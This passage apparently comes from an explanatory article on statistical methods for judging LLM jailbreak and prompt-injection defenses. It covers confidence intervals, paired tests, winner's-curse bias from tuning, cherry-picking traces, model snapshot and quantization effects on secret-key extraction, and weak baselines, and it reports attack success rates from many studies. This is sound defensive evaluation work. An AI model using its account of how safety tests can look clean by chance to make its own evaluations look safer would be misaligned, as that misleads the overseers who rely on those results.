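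The right method is to average the replies to each request and treat the 100 averages as the data. Extra replies to each request still reduce the variance, but only up to a limit. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the requests. Compared with one reply per request, two cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. On those assumptions, five replies to each of 100 requests give about the same precision as 214 independent replies.

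Different requests can be related too. Authors often build a list from a few templates, or by paraphrasing a small set of originals, and a defense that stops one version tends to stop the rest. Statisticians call such groups clusters and correct for them with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the average size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, with 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out that clusters of 10 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9. If the 100 requests in the invented test came from ten templates like that, they would be worth about 53, and the interval for the best cell would widen from 2.8%–12.5% to very roughly 2%–16%.

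The correction can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In small tests the adjustment may not be enough, since even the cluster-adjusted intervals in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues contained the true rate less often than they should have.

For an example from a real safety report, Kaur uses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and found four that drew a response judged worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for four in 328 is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the total number of bad ones. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were bad. A reader can therefore work out the share of prompts that drew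 at least one bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users would experience.

### Before and after on the same requests

A defense paper usually runs the same requests with and without the defense. Some requests are easier for an attacker than others, but using the same requests in both runs cancels out that difference, so the comparison is more precise than it would seem from the two separate intervals. In the invented table, Attack 2 fell from 50% to 30% on Model A. This 20-point drop would have a 95% interval of about 7 to 33 points if the two runs used separate lists of requests, but about 12 to 28 if they used the same list and the defense stopped 20 of the successful attacks and let no new ones through.

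McNemar's test suits this design. It uses only the requests whose outcome changed, counting those on which the attack worked only without the defense (*s*) and those on which it worked only with the defense (*t*). If the defense made no difference, each of these requests would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the chance that *s* + *t* tosses would split at least as unevenly as *s* and *t* did. For *s* = 20 and *t* = 0, it is about two in a million.

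Papers rarely give *s* and *t*, but a reader can still draw some conclusions from the totals, because *s* − *t* must equal the drop. In the invented table, all three cells for Attack 1 and the cells for Attack 2 on Models A and B pass McNemar's test at the usual 5% level whatever the values of *s* and *t*. Attack 2 on Model C, where the ASR fell from 30% to 24%, passes only if *t* is zero. None of the six cells for Attacks 3 and 4 can pass.

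So no single cell gives good evidence that the defense either lowers or raises the success of Attacks 3 and 4. The rise from 10% to 12% on Model C, which is the basis for the headline "Can raise attack success by 20%", is a net change of two requests.

Twelve tests also give a useless defense twelve chances to pass by luck. If the tests were independent, it would pass at least one at the 5% level 46% of the time. Holm's correction accounts for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. With it, three of the five safe cells could fall short if *s* and *t* were both large, so the paper would need to report those counts.

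Rankings of several close competitors are even less reliable. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models on how consistently they analyzed the structure of a prompt, then resampled the prompts at random many times. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, but the top two each kept theirs in only 68%. The study wasn't about defenses, but a results table that prints the lowest ASR in bold has the same weakness.

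### What a clean result can prove

The rule of three gives the highest harm rate that is compatible with a clean result. Kaur takes up a related question, which is how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the model's true rate of harmful replies is either *p*₁, which would be too high, or a lower rate *p*₀, which would be acceptable. After *n* independent prompts with no harmful reply, the likelihood ratio is:

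likelihood ratio = ((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀))ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

A defense that fails on 0.1% of prompts is 0.77 times as likely to get a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts as one that fails on 0.05%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44% after seeing a perfect score, because both rates are so low that a perfect score was likely in either case.

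Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ ÷ ln((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀))

Kaur's worked values are for a choice between a given harm rate and half that rate:

| Change in the odds from a clean result | 1% or 0.5% | 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.01% or 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (τ = 0.5) | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
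| Hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row would suit someone who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The required number grows in proportion to the harm's rarity. Kaur concludes that ordinary test lists are long enough for common harms but far too short for rare, catastrophic ones, and that the field should ask for other kinds of evidence about those instead of longer lists. This matters little for a defense that takes the ASR from 60% to 6%, since 100 requests are plenty to show that the rate fell, but it matters a great deal for claims that a defense stops practically everything.

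Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure, and presents this as proof that the method isn't biased against benchmarks. This finding needs care because, at that rate, the single failure is also evidence of safety. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favors the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. Kaur is therefore comparing a very good result with a fairly good one. Below a rate of about 0.27%, a single failure does count against the model, and below about 0.13% it outweighs a clean result.

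Kaur also estimated how likely each of eight widely used test suites would be to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers usually want this probability, called the test's power, to be at least 80%, but none of the eight reached that level. Their power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench had 22.6%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models being compared.

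Kaur assumed the harm rates in the audit, so the suites differ there only in their number of prompts. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless ones that a model should answer, and SafetyBench is multiple choice, so neither suite measures how often a model gives harmful help. The figure of 3,700 is also based on treating the two models' results as separate samples, so a paired test on one list should need fewer prompts.

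All of these results depend on the prompts being roughly independent. When a list is built from templates, its prompts form clusters, which make a clean result more likely by chance and so less informative. The numbers in the table are therefore minimums for such a list. The independence assumption is most likely to fail in an adaptive attack, where a person or program adjusts each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts the whole attack as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts.

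Even one campaign can provide a lot of evidence. Kaur gives the hypothetical case of an attacker who would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failure by that attacker is as informative as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But to claim this, a laboratory has to know how often its attackers succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratories report that rate.

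### How often papers report any of this

Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), *Measuring what Matters*, which found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Twenty-nine experts read the papers for the review, most of which were recent and none later than 2024. Their classifications were somewhat rough, with only moderate agreement on the 46 papers that two people read, but no plausible error would turn 16% into a majority.

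Neighboring fields do better at reporting uncertainty. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), the share of papers in that field that report standard deviations for more than 30% of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Of the 168 papers reviewed in *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026), 48.81% reported statistical tests, but only 13.69% corrected for running several tests.

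No similar count seems to exist for papers on safety defenses. The closest is Kaur's preliminary look at nine public reports on frontier models, which found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. A reader needs both numbers to calculate a Wilson interval.

*VERA* (2025), a paper on a jailbreak attack, answers "No" to the question about statistical significance on its NeurIPS conference checklist. It explains that repeating the runs with several seeds would cost too much, and that well-known jailbreak papers don't report error bars either. Cost is a fair objection to repeated runs, especially for a defense that needs training, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a Wilson interval, which needs no new runs. Official guidance may gradually change this habit. Arawjo notes that the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and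 Technology ask for confidence intervals in proposed guidelines.

### A defense paper that gives an interval

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do better than most in *PACE*. Their defense protects AI agents, which are models that can send emails, write files and use other software. It checks each action just before the agent carries it out. To test it against an adaptive attacker, they picked 30 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A second copy of the model under attack then wrote new versions of the attack, four per round, until one worked or 50 attempts had failed. The attacker succeeded on 21 of the 30 without the defense and on none with it. Li and colleagues report a 95% Wilson interval of 0 to 11.4% for the second result.

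The paper also states plainly what it hasn't shown. Its main tables have no confidence intervals, and the experiment that switches parts of the defense on and off was run only once, with one seed. The paper names the tests needed to claim significance, McNemar's with Holm's correction, and makes no such claim. This restraint is sensible because the samples can be small. In one row of that experiment, the attack success rate ranges from 0% to 16.7%, but the benchmark contributed only 24 cases, so the whole range is at most four successes. The abstract is less cautious, since it counts the defense as strictly best in 62 of 79 comparisons without allowing for chance in any of them.

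Even the 11.4% applies only to cases like the 30 tested. Li and colleagues drew those cases from the attacks that ask for something the user never authorized, which is what the defense checks for. About 40% of the benchmark's 629 combinations don't belong to that group. They also ran the adaptive attack on only one of their three models, Qwen. With the defense on, the benchmark's ordinary attacks had never succeeded on Qwen, but the most effective group of them succeeded 5.09% of the time on DeepSeek and 8.11% on ChatGPT.

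## Finding how the reported configuration was chosen

A confidence interval depends on the assumption that the researchers would have reported the result whatever it was. If they tried twelve versions of a defense and published the one with the lowest ASR, that assumption is false, and the defense can seem to have improved even if none of the changes helped.

### The best of twelve equal versions

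Suppose a team writes twelve versions of a defense that differ only in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Every version has a true ASR of exactly 20%, and the team tests each one on a separate list of 100 requests. The twelve measured rates scatter around 20% with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

How far the lowest one falls depends on how many versions the team tried. Write *m* for the average height, in standard errors, of the largest of *N* random draws from a bell curve. For twelve draws, *m* is 1.63. The bell curve is symmetric, so the same number works for the lowest draw:

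expected lowest ASR = true ASR − *m* × standard error = 20 − 1.63 × 4 = 13.5%

The team could report that its chosen prompt lowers the ASR from 20% to 13.5%, a cut of about a third, even though all twelve prompts are equally good. The 13.5% figure comes from the bell curve, which is an approximation. Working from whole numbers of successes gives 13.7%.

Error bars give little protection. There is about a 27% chance that at least one of the twelve scores 12% or less, which is low enough for its 95% Wilson interval to miss the true rate of 20%.

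| Versions tried | Expected lowest ASR, 100 requests each | Expected lowest ASR, 500 requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| 12 | 13.5% | 17.1% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 16.0% |

The first few tries produce most of the false gain. Going from one version to four lowers the expected figure by about four points, while going from 12 to 50 lowers it by only another 2.5, so a team that tried just a few prompts may still have a sizable false gain.

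Economists call the effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Arbuzov (2026) in *Decision System Engineering* applies the same formula to auctions and to choosing among machine learning models.

In the invented results table, the best cell's 54-point drop has a standard error of about 5 points, so picking the luckiest of twelve cells might account for only 8 of those points. A re-test of that cell would probably confirm most of the drop.

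### Fresh requests, shared luck and real differences

If the team runs its winning prompt on 100 new requests, the expected ASR is 20% again. The prompt won by luck on the old list, and that luck doesn't carry over. This check works only if the team uses the new list once, because running all twelve prompts on it and picking again would bring back the false gain.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) follows this rule on the attack side. Its developers chose each attack's settings by looking for the highest ASR on about 15 development prompts, and they excluded those prompts from the benchmark's results. Fifteen prompts are too few to find the best settings reliably, but a poor choice doesn't inflate the published numbers.

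Most teams would test all twelve versions on the same list, which shrinks the false gain. A request that is hard to defend against is hard for every version, and as Arbuzov points out, an error that moves every score equally can't change the winner. If ρ is the correlation between the versions' errors, the formula becomes:

expected lowest ASR = true ASR − *m* × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

The lowest of the twelve should be near 15.4% if the correlation is 0.5, and near 17.9% if it is 0.9. The luck that all twelve share remains as ordinary uncertainty about the list.

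Versions of a defense usually differ somewhat, so part of the best-scoring version's lead is real. Suppose the twelve true ASRs average 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as the noise. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured ASR should be about 10.8%, and that version's true ASR about 15.4%. The team was right to pick that version, but half of its apparent advantage will disappear on new requests.

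Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions and solving math problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. In a preregistered study, the final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

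Those loops reused one small set over many rounds, which biases scores more than choosing once among twelve prompts, and none of the tasks involved a defense. The remedy should carry over to defense papers more easily than the exact size of the bias. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items the loop had never used removed the bias on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

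### Twenty-seven private variants

Readers rarely learn how many versions a team tried. One exception involved Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

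To see how much this helped, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different late-stage versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Their simulation is weaker evidence. The simulated gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in the paper's summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on a variance that the researchers picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Both sides had a stake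 in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

LMArena also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that may publish the higher of two equally good models' scores benefits from this noise. The intervals imply a standard error of roughly 11 points, and with that much noise the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 22 points. LMArena's lower estimate would fit ratings with a standard error of about 5 points, which more votes would produce. Apart from the 100-point figure, the two sides' numbers are easier to reconcile than their language suggests.

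The operators' better argument is that new votes after a model's release gradually remove the bias. If the old votes still count toward the rating, it takes as many new votes as old ones to halve the bias. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in. The site, now called Arena, updated its policy in April 2026, but it kept that label and still lets developers test multiple variants.

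New votes don't update the results in a defense paper, so a lucky result stands until someone repeats the test. If the paper reported every version tried, readers could at least correct for the luck themselves. Maple and colleagues propose that attack papers list every variant tested with its attack success rate (ASR), and report the mean next to the best. The same list would suit defense papers.

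### Choices that leave traces

When a paper doesn't say how many versions its authors tried, a reader has to look for signs of selection. Questionable practices in testing language models fall into three categories. Contamination means that information from the test has influenced the system being tested. Cherry-picking means choosing among runs, settings or competing systems after seeing their results. Misreporting means describing the work misleadingly, such as by reporting a single run without error bars or making a broad claim from a narrow test.

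One act can fall into all three categories. A team that picks the best of twelve system prompts on its test requests has contaminated the test and cherry-picked the result. If it never mentions the other eleven prompts, it has also misreported the work. Many such practices can happen by accident, because researchers have to tune a defense to make it work, and it is easy to tune it on whatever requests are at hand.

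| Choice made after seeing results | Trace it may leave in the paper |
|---|---|
| Model | A model appears in the undefended results but not in the defended ones, or side experiments use a different model from the main table |
| Threshold | A filter's cutoff is an odd value such as 0.37, with no account of the data used to set it |
| System prompt | The paper gives one exact wording and doesn't say whether the authors tried others |
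| Dataset subset | The number of requests doesn't match the published size of the list, or changes between tables |
| Stopping point | Training or an attack ends at an unexplained step, or a curve stops while it is still rising |
| Seed | The seed is unusual, changes between experiments or is missing |

Each of these traces is a reason to look for an explanation in the appendix or the code, not proof that anyone picked a favorable result. Sometimes the paper has already given an explanation. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) states that it left some models out of its tests with defenses because some combinations gave incomplete or irregular replies. It also used a new set of 74 prompts for those tests. The disclosure is good practice, but the figures with and without defenses come from different prompts and partly different models. The dropped combinations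 also matter to anyone choosing a defense, because a defense that makes a model break off mid-reply has a serious drawback.

Missing cells are easier to handle, because a reader can fill them in pessimistically. If the invented table had left blank the three cells where the ASR stayed the same or rose, the defense would appear to reduce the mean ASR by 39% over the other nine cells, compared with 34% for the full table. A reader who knows the undefended rates could recover the 34% figure by assuming that the defense had no effect in the blank cells. If a paper's conclusion still holds under this assumption, the gaps matter little, unless the defense substantially raised the ASR in those cells.

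The stopping point matters most for defenses that are supposed to survive further training by an attacker. An attacker who has downloaded the model decides how long to train, so the defender can't choose the stopping point. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six such defenses by keeping the settings and the attack fixed and continuing the attack for three full passes through the training data. It reports that the defenses erode as training continues. It also cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues on two published defenses, RepNoise and TAR, in which new seeds or modest changes to the attack's training setup overturned the original conclusions.

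Seeds can affect results a great deal even when nobody has selected one for its results. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), which proposes an attack, used seed 42 for all of its main results and then tried two others. On one model, one of its two measures of attack success was 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65 across the three seeds. The paper calls this variation "not substantial", which understates it. Seed 42 is programmers' customary default, and it gave the attack its worst result of the three on that model and its best on another, so there's no sign of selection. Because lower attack success favors a defense, a defense paper using the same default would have looked better on the first model without any selection.

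### A correction for selected datasets

In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) worked out how much a researcher can gain by choosing which datasets to publish results for. In their model, a researcher tries a new method on many datasets, and its improvements across them follow a bell curve. The researcher publishes only the best results, and readers apply a standard significance test as if those results were a random sample.

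Requiring more datasets makes cheating easier if the researcher can still leave out more than half, because publishing more results lowers the average improvement needed for significance without lowering the average of the top third. With ten published results, the average improvement has to exceed only about 0.52 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the method is useless and the researcher publishes the best ten of 30 results, their average will be a little over 1 standard deviation, twice that threshold.

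An obvious correction is to compare the published average with the average a useless method would get on its best ten of 30 datasets. Komiyama and Maehara call this the conservative *p*-value and see two drawbacks. The reader must know that there were 30 datasets, which papers seldom report, and the test is so strict that many real but modest improvements fail it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several later corrections for randomized experiments. According to the paper, probably none is best for every purpose, since an unbiased estimate and a reliable interval are separate goals.

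Komiyama and Maehara prefer to check after publication. The researcher reports an ordinary test, but has to show an improvement above some minimum size. An "inspector" then runs the method on a fresh random sample of datasets and compares the two averages. With results scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the test statistic is:

*Z* = (published mean − inspector's mean) ÷ √(1/*P* + 1/*I*)

where *P* is the number of published datasets and *I* is the number that the inspector tried. A value above about 1.64 suggests, at the 5% level, that the published datasets were unusually favorable.

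They tried this on 66 real datasets with two standard methods for sorting data into two classes, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. The trees were better on average. A researcher who published results for only the five datasets most favorable to logistic regression could claim that it was better, with a *p*-value of about 0.003. An inspector who drew five datasets at random caught the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials.

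For a defense, the inspector would run the system on request lists and attacks that its authors didn't choose. Random sampling is harder to apply here than to the 66 datasets, which were a fixed collection, because nobody has a complete collection of jailbreaks to draw from and attackers don't choose theirs at random. The method is therefore better at showing that a paper's tests were unusually easy than at estimating how well the defense would work in use.

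### Whether papers identify the configuration at all

An inspector also has to know exactly what to re-test. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls in security research with language models. These included test data leaking into training, overgeneralizing from one model to others, and failing to identify the exact model. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then settled their differences, and only 25 of the 648 ratings had to go to a larger group.

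Every paper had at least one pitfall, but this is less serious than it sounds because one pitfall accounts for most of the result. That pitfall is describing models too vaguely to identify them, for instance by giving a product name without a version. It affected at least some of the models in 86% of the papers, and none of those papers mentioned it. Across all pitfalls, the papers discussed only 15.7% of those that the reviewers judged at least likely to be present.

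Evertz and colleagues then tested whether the missing details matter. They gave each model a secret key to keep confidential and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The older of two snapshots (dated versions) of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key 4.63% of the time, and the newer one 16.11%. Researchers who tested the newer snapshot without a defense and the older one with a defense could therefore report a 71% reduction for a defense that does nothing, while truthfully labeling both models "GPT-3.5 Turbo". The gaps were smaller for other models. GPT-4's two snapshots leaked the key 9.56% and 8.05% of the time, and the three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo all fell between 1.8% and 2.4%, differences small enough to be explained by chance.

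For open models, the missing detail is often quantization, storing a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Evertz and colleagues tested quantized versions from Ollama and TheBloke. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for some of them.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
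| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Two 4-bit versions of CodeLlama differ by more than 40 points, a larger effect than many papers report for their defenses. Evertz and colleagues observe that heavily compressed models seem more vulnerable, but the pattern isn't consistent. Ollama's 2-bit Llama 2 was the most resistant version of that model, perhaps because it was too degraded to repeat the key. A reader therefore can't correct for an unstated quantization level and has to find out which version the authors ran.

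These results don't show that anyone chose a version because it made a defense look better. An author who writes "GPT-4" without a date may have used the only snapshot available that day, and Evertz and colleagues say they don't mean to assign blame. The 15.7% figure also isn't specific to defense papers, because only about half of the 72 papers concerned the security or safety of language models themselves, and those included attacks. The rest used models for jobs such as finding bugs in software. Evertz and colleagues reported the pitfalls only as totals, to avoid damaging reputations, so readers can't look up the results for a particular defense paper.

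## Checking what the defense was compared with

A paper can report its model and settings exactly and still make a weak defense look strong by comparing it with something worse. A drop in attack success rate (ASR) from 60% without the defense to 6% with it, on the same model, is much less impressive if adding one sentence to the system prompt would have lowered the rate to 10%.

A defense paper should include three comparisons: with the undefended model, with the simplest alternative that needs few resources, and with the strongest competing defense, tuned as thoroughly as the new one. The first comparison only shows whether the defense has any effect, so someone choosing between defenses needs the other two.

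### A starting model that was unusually easy to attack

The more often attacks succeed on the undefended model, the more room a defense has to lower the rate. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* shows how much models differ even on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, complied with 58% of these requests within five tries and 98% within 80. Llama 2, from the same year, complied with 4% and 9%.

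Asking directly, with 80 tries, worked at least as well on Vicuna as each of the four automated attacks given the same number of tries. A large drop in attack success rate on Vicuna may therefore mean only that the defense made Vicuna refuse requests that Llama 2 already refused.

There can be a good reason to test defenses on a weak model. In pilot runs for *CASCADE*, the attacks almost never worked on the most advanced commercial models, which left little room for a defense to lower the success rate. *CASCADE* therefore tested its defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where attacks often succeed without a defense, making it easier to tell good defenses from bad ones.

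It then retested its three recommended combinations of defenses on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using a mostly different list of 200 requests. The combinations cut ASR by 85% to 100%, similar to the 87% to 97% on the old models. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on an easy starting point. But the table for the retest gives only the percentage cuts, so a reader can't work out from it how often attacks on the newer models still succeed.

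### No cheap alternative

In the invented results table, the defense lowers the ASR of Attack 1 on Model A from 60% to 6%, a 90% cut. Suppose that a one-sentence reminder to refuse harmful requests would have lowered it to 10%. Compared with the reminder, the defense cuts ASR from 10% to 6%, which is a 40% cut and a difference of four requests out of 100. Even if the defense stopped every attack that the reminder stopped and four more, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of 0.125, so the paper would have no good evidence that its defense works better than the reminder.

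Something like this happened in *CASCADE*. One of the defenses it tested, the self-reminder, is fixed, ordinary text telling the model to answer responsibly. Two others, RPO and DPP, add text found by computer optimization. The self-reminder cut ASR by an average of 18.1%, against 2.2% for RPO and 2.1% for DPP. It also did less damage to ordinary answers. The rate at which a judge model preferred them to a reference model's answers fell by 6.7% with the self-reminder, 7.1% with DPP and 16.3% with RPO.

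Small filters can also do well. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, cut ASR by 54.0% and lowered answer quality by only 0.8%. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that is improbable under a language model, needed a model about 80 times as large, cut ASR by 19.2% and lowered quality by 8.9%. Anyone proposing a new filter as large as the perplexity filter should probably have to beat Prompt Guard 2 first.

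### A rival at its default settings

RPO and DPP might have done better with more tuning. *CASCADE* took the optimized text for both from their authors' repositories and used it on models it may not have been optimized for. This is a fair test of the published text, since many people would use it that way, but a weaker test of the method. For a third defense, which shows the model sample refusals, the paper used ten samples instead of the original authors' one or two. Changes like this can improve or worsen a competing defense's results, and readers can judge them only because the paper lists them.

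Researchers who propose a new defense have strong reason to tune it carefully and little reason to tune the defenses they compare it with. The team in the previous section, which picked the best of twelve equally good system prompts, would expect a score of 13.5%. If it then ran an equally good competing defense once, it would expect that defense to get the true score of 20%. The team could then report that it had beaten the state of the art by about a third.

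Trying twelve versions of the rival defense on the same terms would remove this advantage on average. A paper should therefore list the settings it tried for its rivals as well as for its own defense. If it doesn't, a reader can look up a rival's ASR in the paper that introduced it. A much higher ASR in the new paper may have an innocent cause, such as a different model or stronger attacks, but the authors should explain it.

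### Comparing at equal cost

Any filter can lower ASR by refusing more requests. A program that blocks 30% of requests at random would lower an ASR of 60% to 42% against an attacker with only one try. It would also refuse 30% of harmless requests.

Real filters are better than that, but most involve the same trade. They give each message a score for how dangerous it looks, and block everything above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff stops more attacks and refuses more harmless requests. Here are two invented filters, each at three cutoffs:

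| False refusal rate | ASR with Filter X | ASR with Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34% | 20% |
| 5% | 19% | 11% |
| 12% | 8% | 4% |

Suppose the paper introducing Filter X sets it to refuse 12% of harmless requests and leaves Filter Y at its default, which refuses 2%. The paper can truthfully report an ASR of 8% for X and 20% for Y, a 60% improvement. But when both filters refuse 2% of harmless requests, X's ASR is 34% and Y's is 20%. Y also has the lower ASR when both refuse 5% or 12%, so X's reported advantage comes only from its stricter cutoff.

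To make the comparison fair, researchers can run both filters on the same harmless requests and adjust one filter's cutoff until the false refusal rates match. With 1,000 harmless requests, a filter refuses 2% if its cutoff lies just below the 20th-highest score. The list needs to be fairly long because a 2% rate measured on only 250 requests (five refusals) has a 95% Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.6%, and Filter X's ASR changes a great deal over that range. The list should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because a filter that never refuses recipe requests may still refuse those.

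Some defenses, such as a fixed system prompt, have no adjustable cutoff. If one of these has a lower ASR than a filter but refuses more harmless requests, researchers can tighten the filter until it refuses as many, then compare the ASRs. When neither defense has a cutoff, a paper can claim a clear win only if its own defense is at least as good on both measures.

It isn't always obvious which cost to hold equal when comparing defenses. On GPT-5.4-mini, *CASCADE* found that a pair of filters cut ASR by 90.4% and refused 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. A set of four filters cut ASR by 92.3% and refused 8.0% of those prompts. But the quality of ordinary answers fell by 6.3% with the pair and only 1.9% with the set of four, and the paper recommends the four for products where answer quality matters most. The better choice depends on what people will ask the system,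 and readers can't make that choice if a paper reports only one of the two costs.

### What an audit of fluid solvers found

The most detailed audit of baselines in machine learning covers physics rather than safety. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use neural networks to solve equations for the motion of fluids, such as air flowing around a wing. Standard solvers can reach almost any accuracy given enough time, and the neural networks are supposed to produce a good enough answer faster.

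McGreivy and Hakim checked each paper against two rules. The first requires the comparison to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, since any solver can run faster by being less accurate. Many papers instead timed their network against the highly accurate solver that had produced its training data. As McGreivy and Hakim point out, by that method a solver run at lower accuracy could appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The second rule requires the network to be compared with an efficient standard method for the equation being solved. When they weren't sure whether a paper had followed a rule, they generally gave it the benefit of the doubt.

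They found 82 papers, available by April 2023, that compared a method's speed with that of a standard solver. Of these, 76 claimed the method was faster, four reported it was slower, and two had similar or mixed results. Of the 76, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, two possibly did, and 14 seemed to make a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to claim smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard solver beat the neural network. Four of the ten results were:

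| Original claim for the neural network | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The researchers who had claimed the 80-fold speedup later repeated their own test with a stronger baseline, which also beat a similar neural solver. However, McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers with simple geometry for their sample of ten, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

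Some papers had a good baseline but left it out of the abstract. Three compared their result with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the main text or appendix, which is similar to outcome switching in clinical trials. Others gave running times for only some equations.

McGreivy and Hakim checked how often abstracts report negative results, using papers that cite the influential study that claimed the 80-fold speedup. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 (94.8%) gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results. Because these papers all cite a study that claimed such a large speedup, their abstracts may be more positive than most.

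They also compared how often papers report speed when it helps their case and when it doesn't. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 80% reported a speed comparison with one in the abstract. For contrast, they looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know are much slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only 8% of those abstracts mentioned the comparison.

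That gap probably overstates the bias, because the group of 76 included only papers that compared speeds somewhere, while the other 60 were not selected that way. Seven of the 60 did compare speeds, and five of those seven put the comparison in the abstract, which isn't far from 80%. The other 53 are more telling. Their authors had all run a standard solver to check their accuracy, so they presumably knew how long it took, but they didn't report it.

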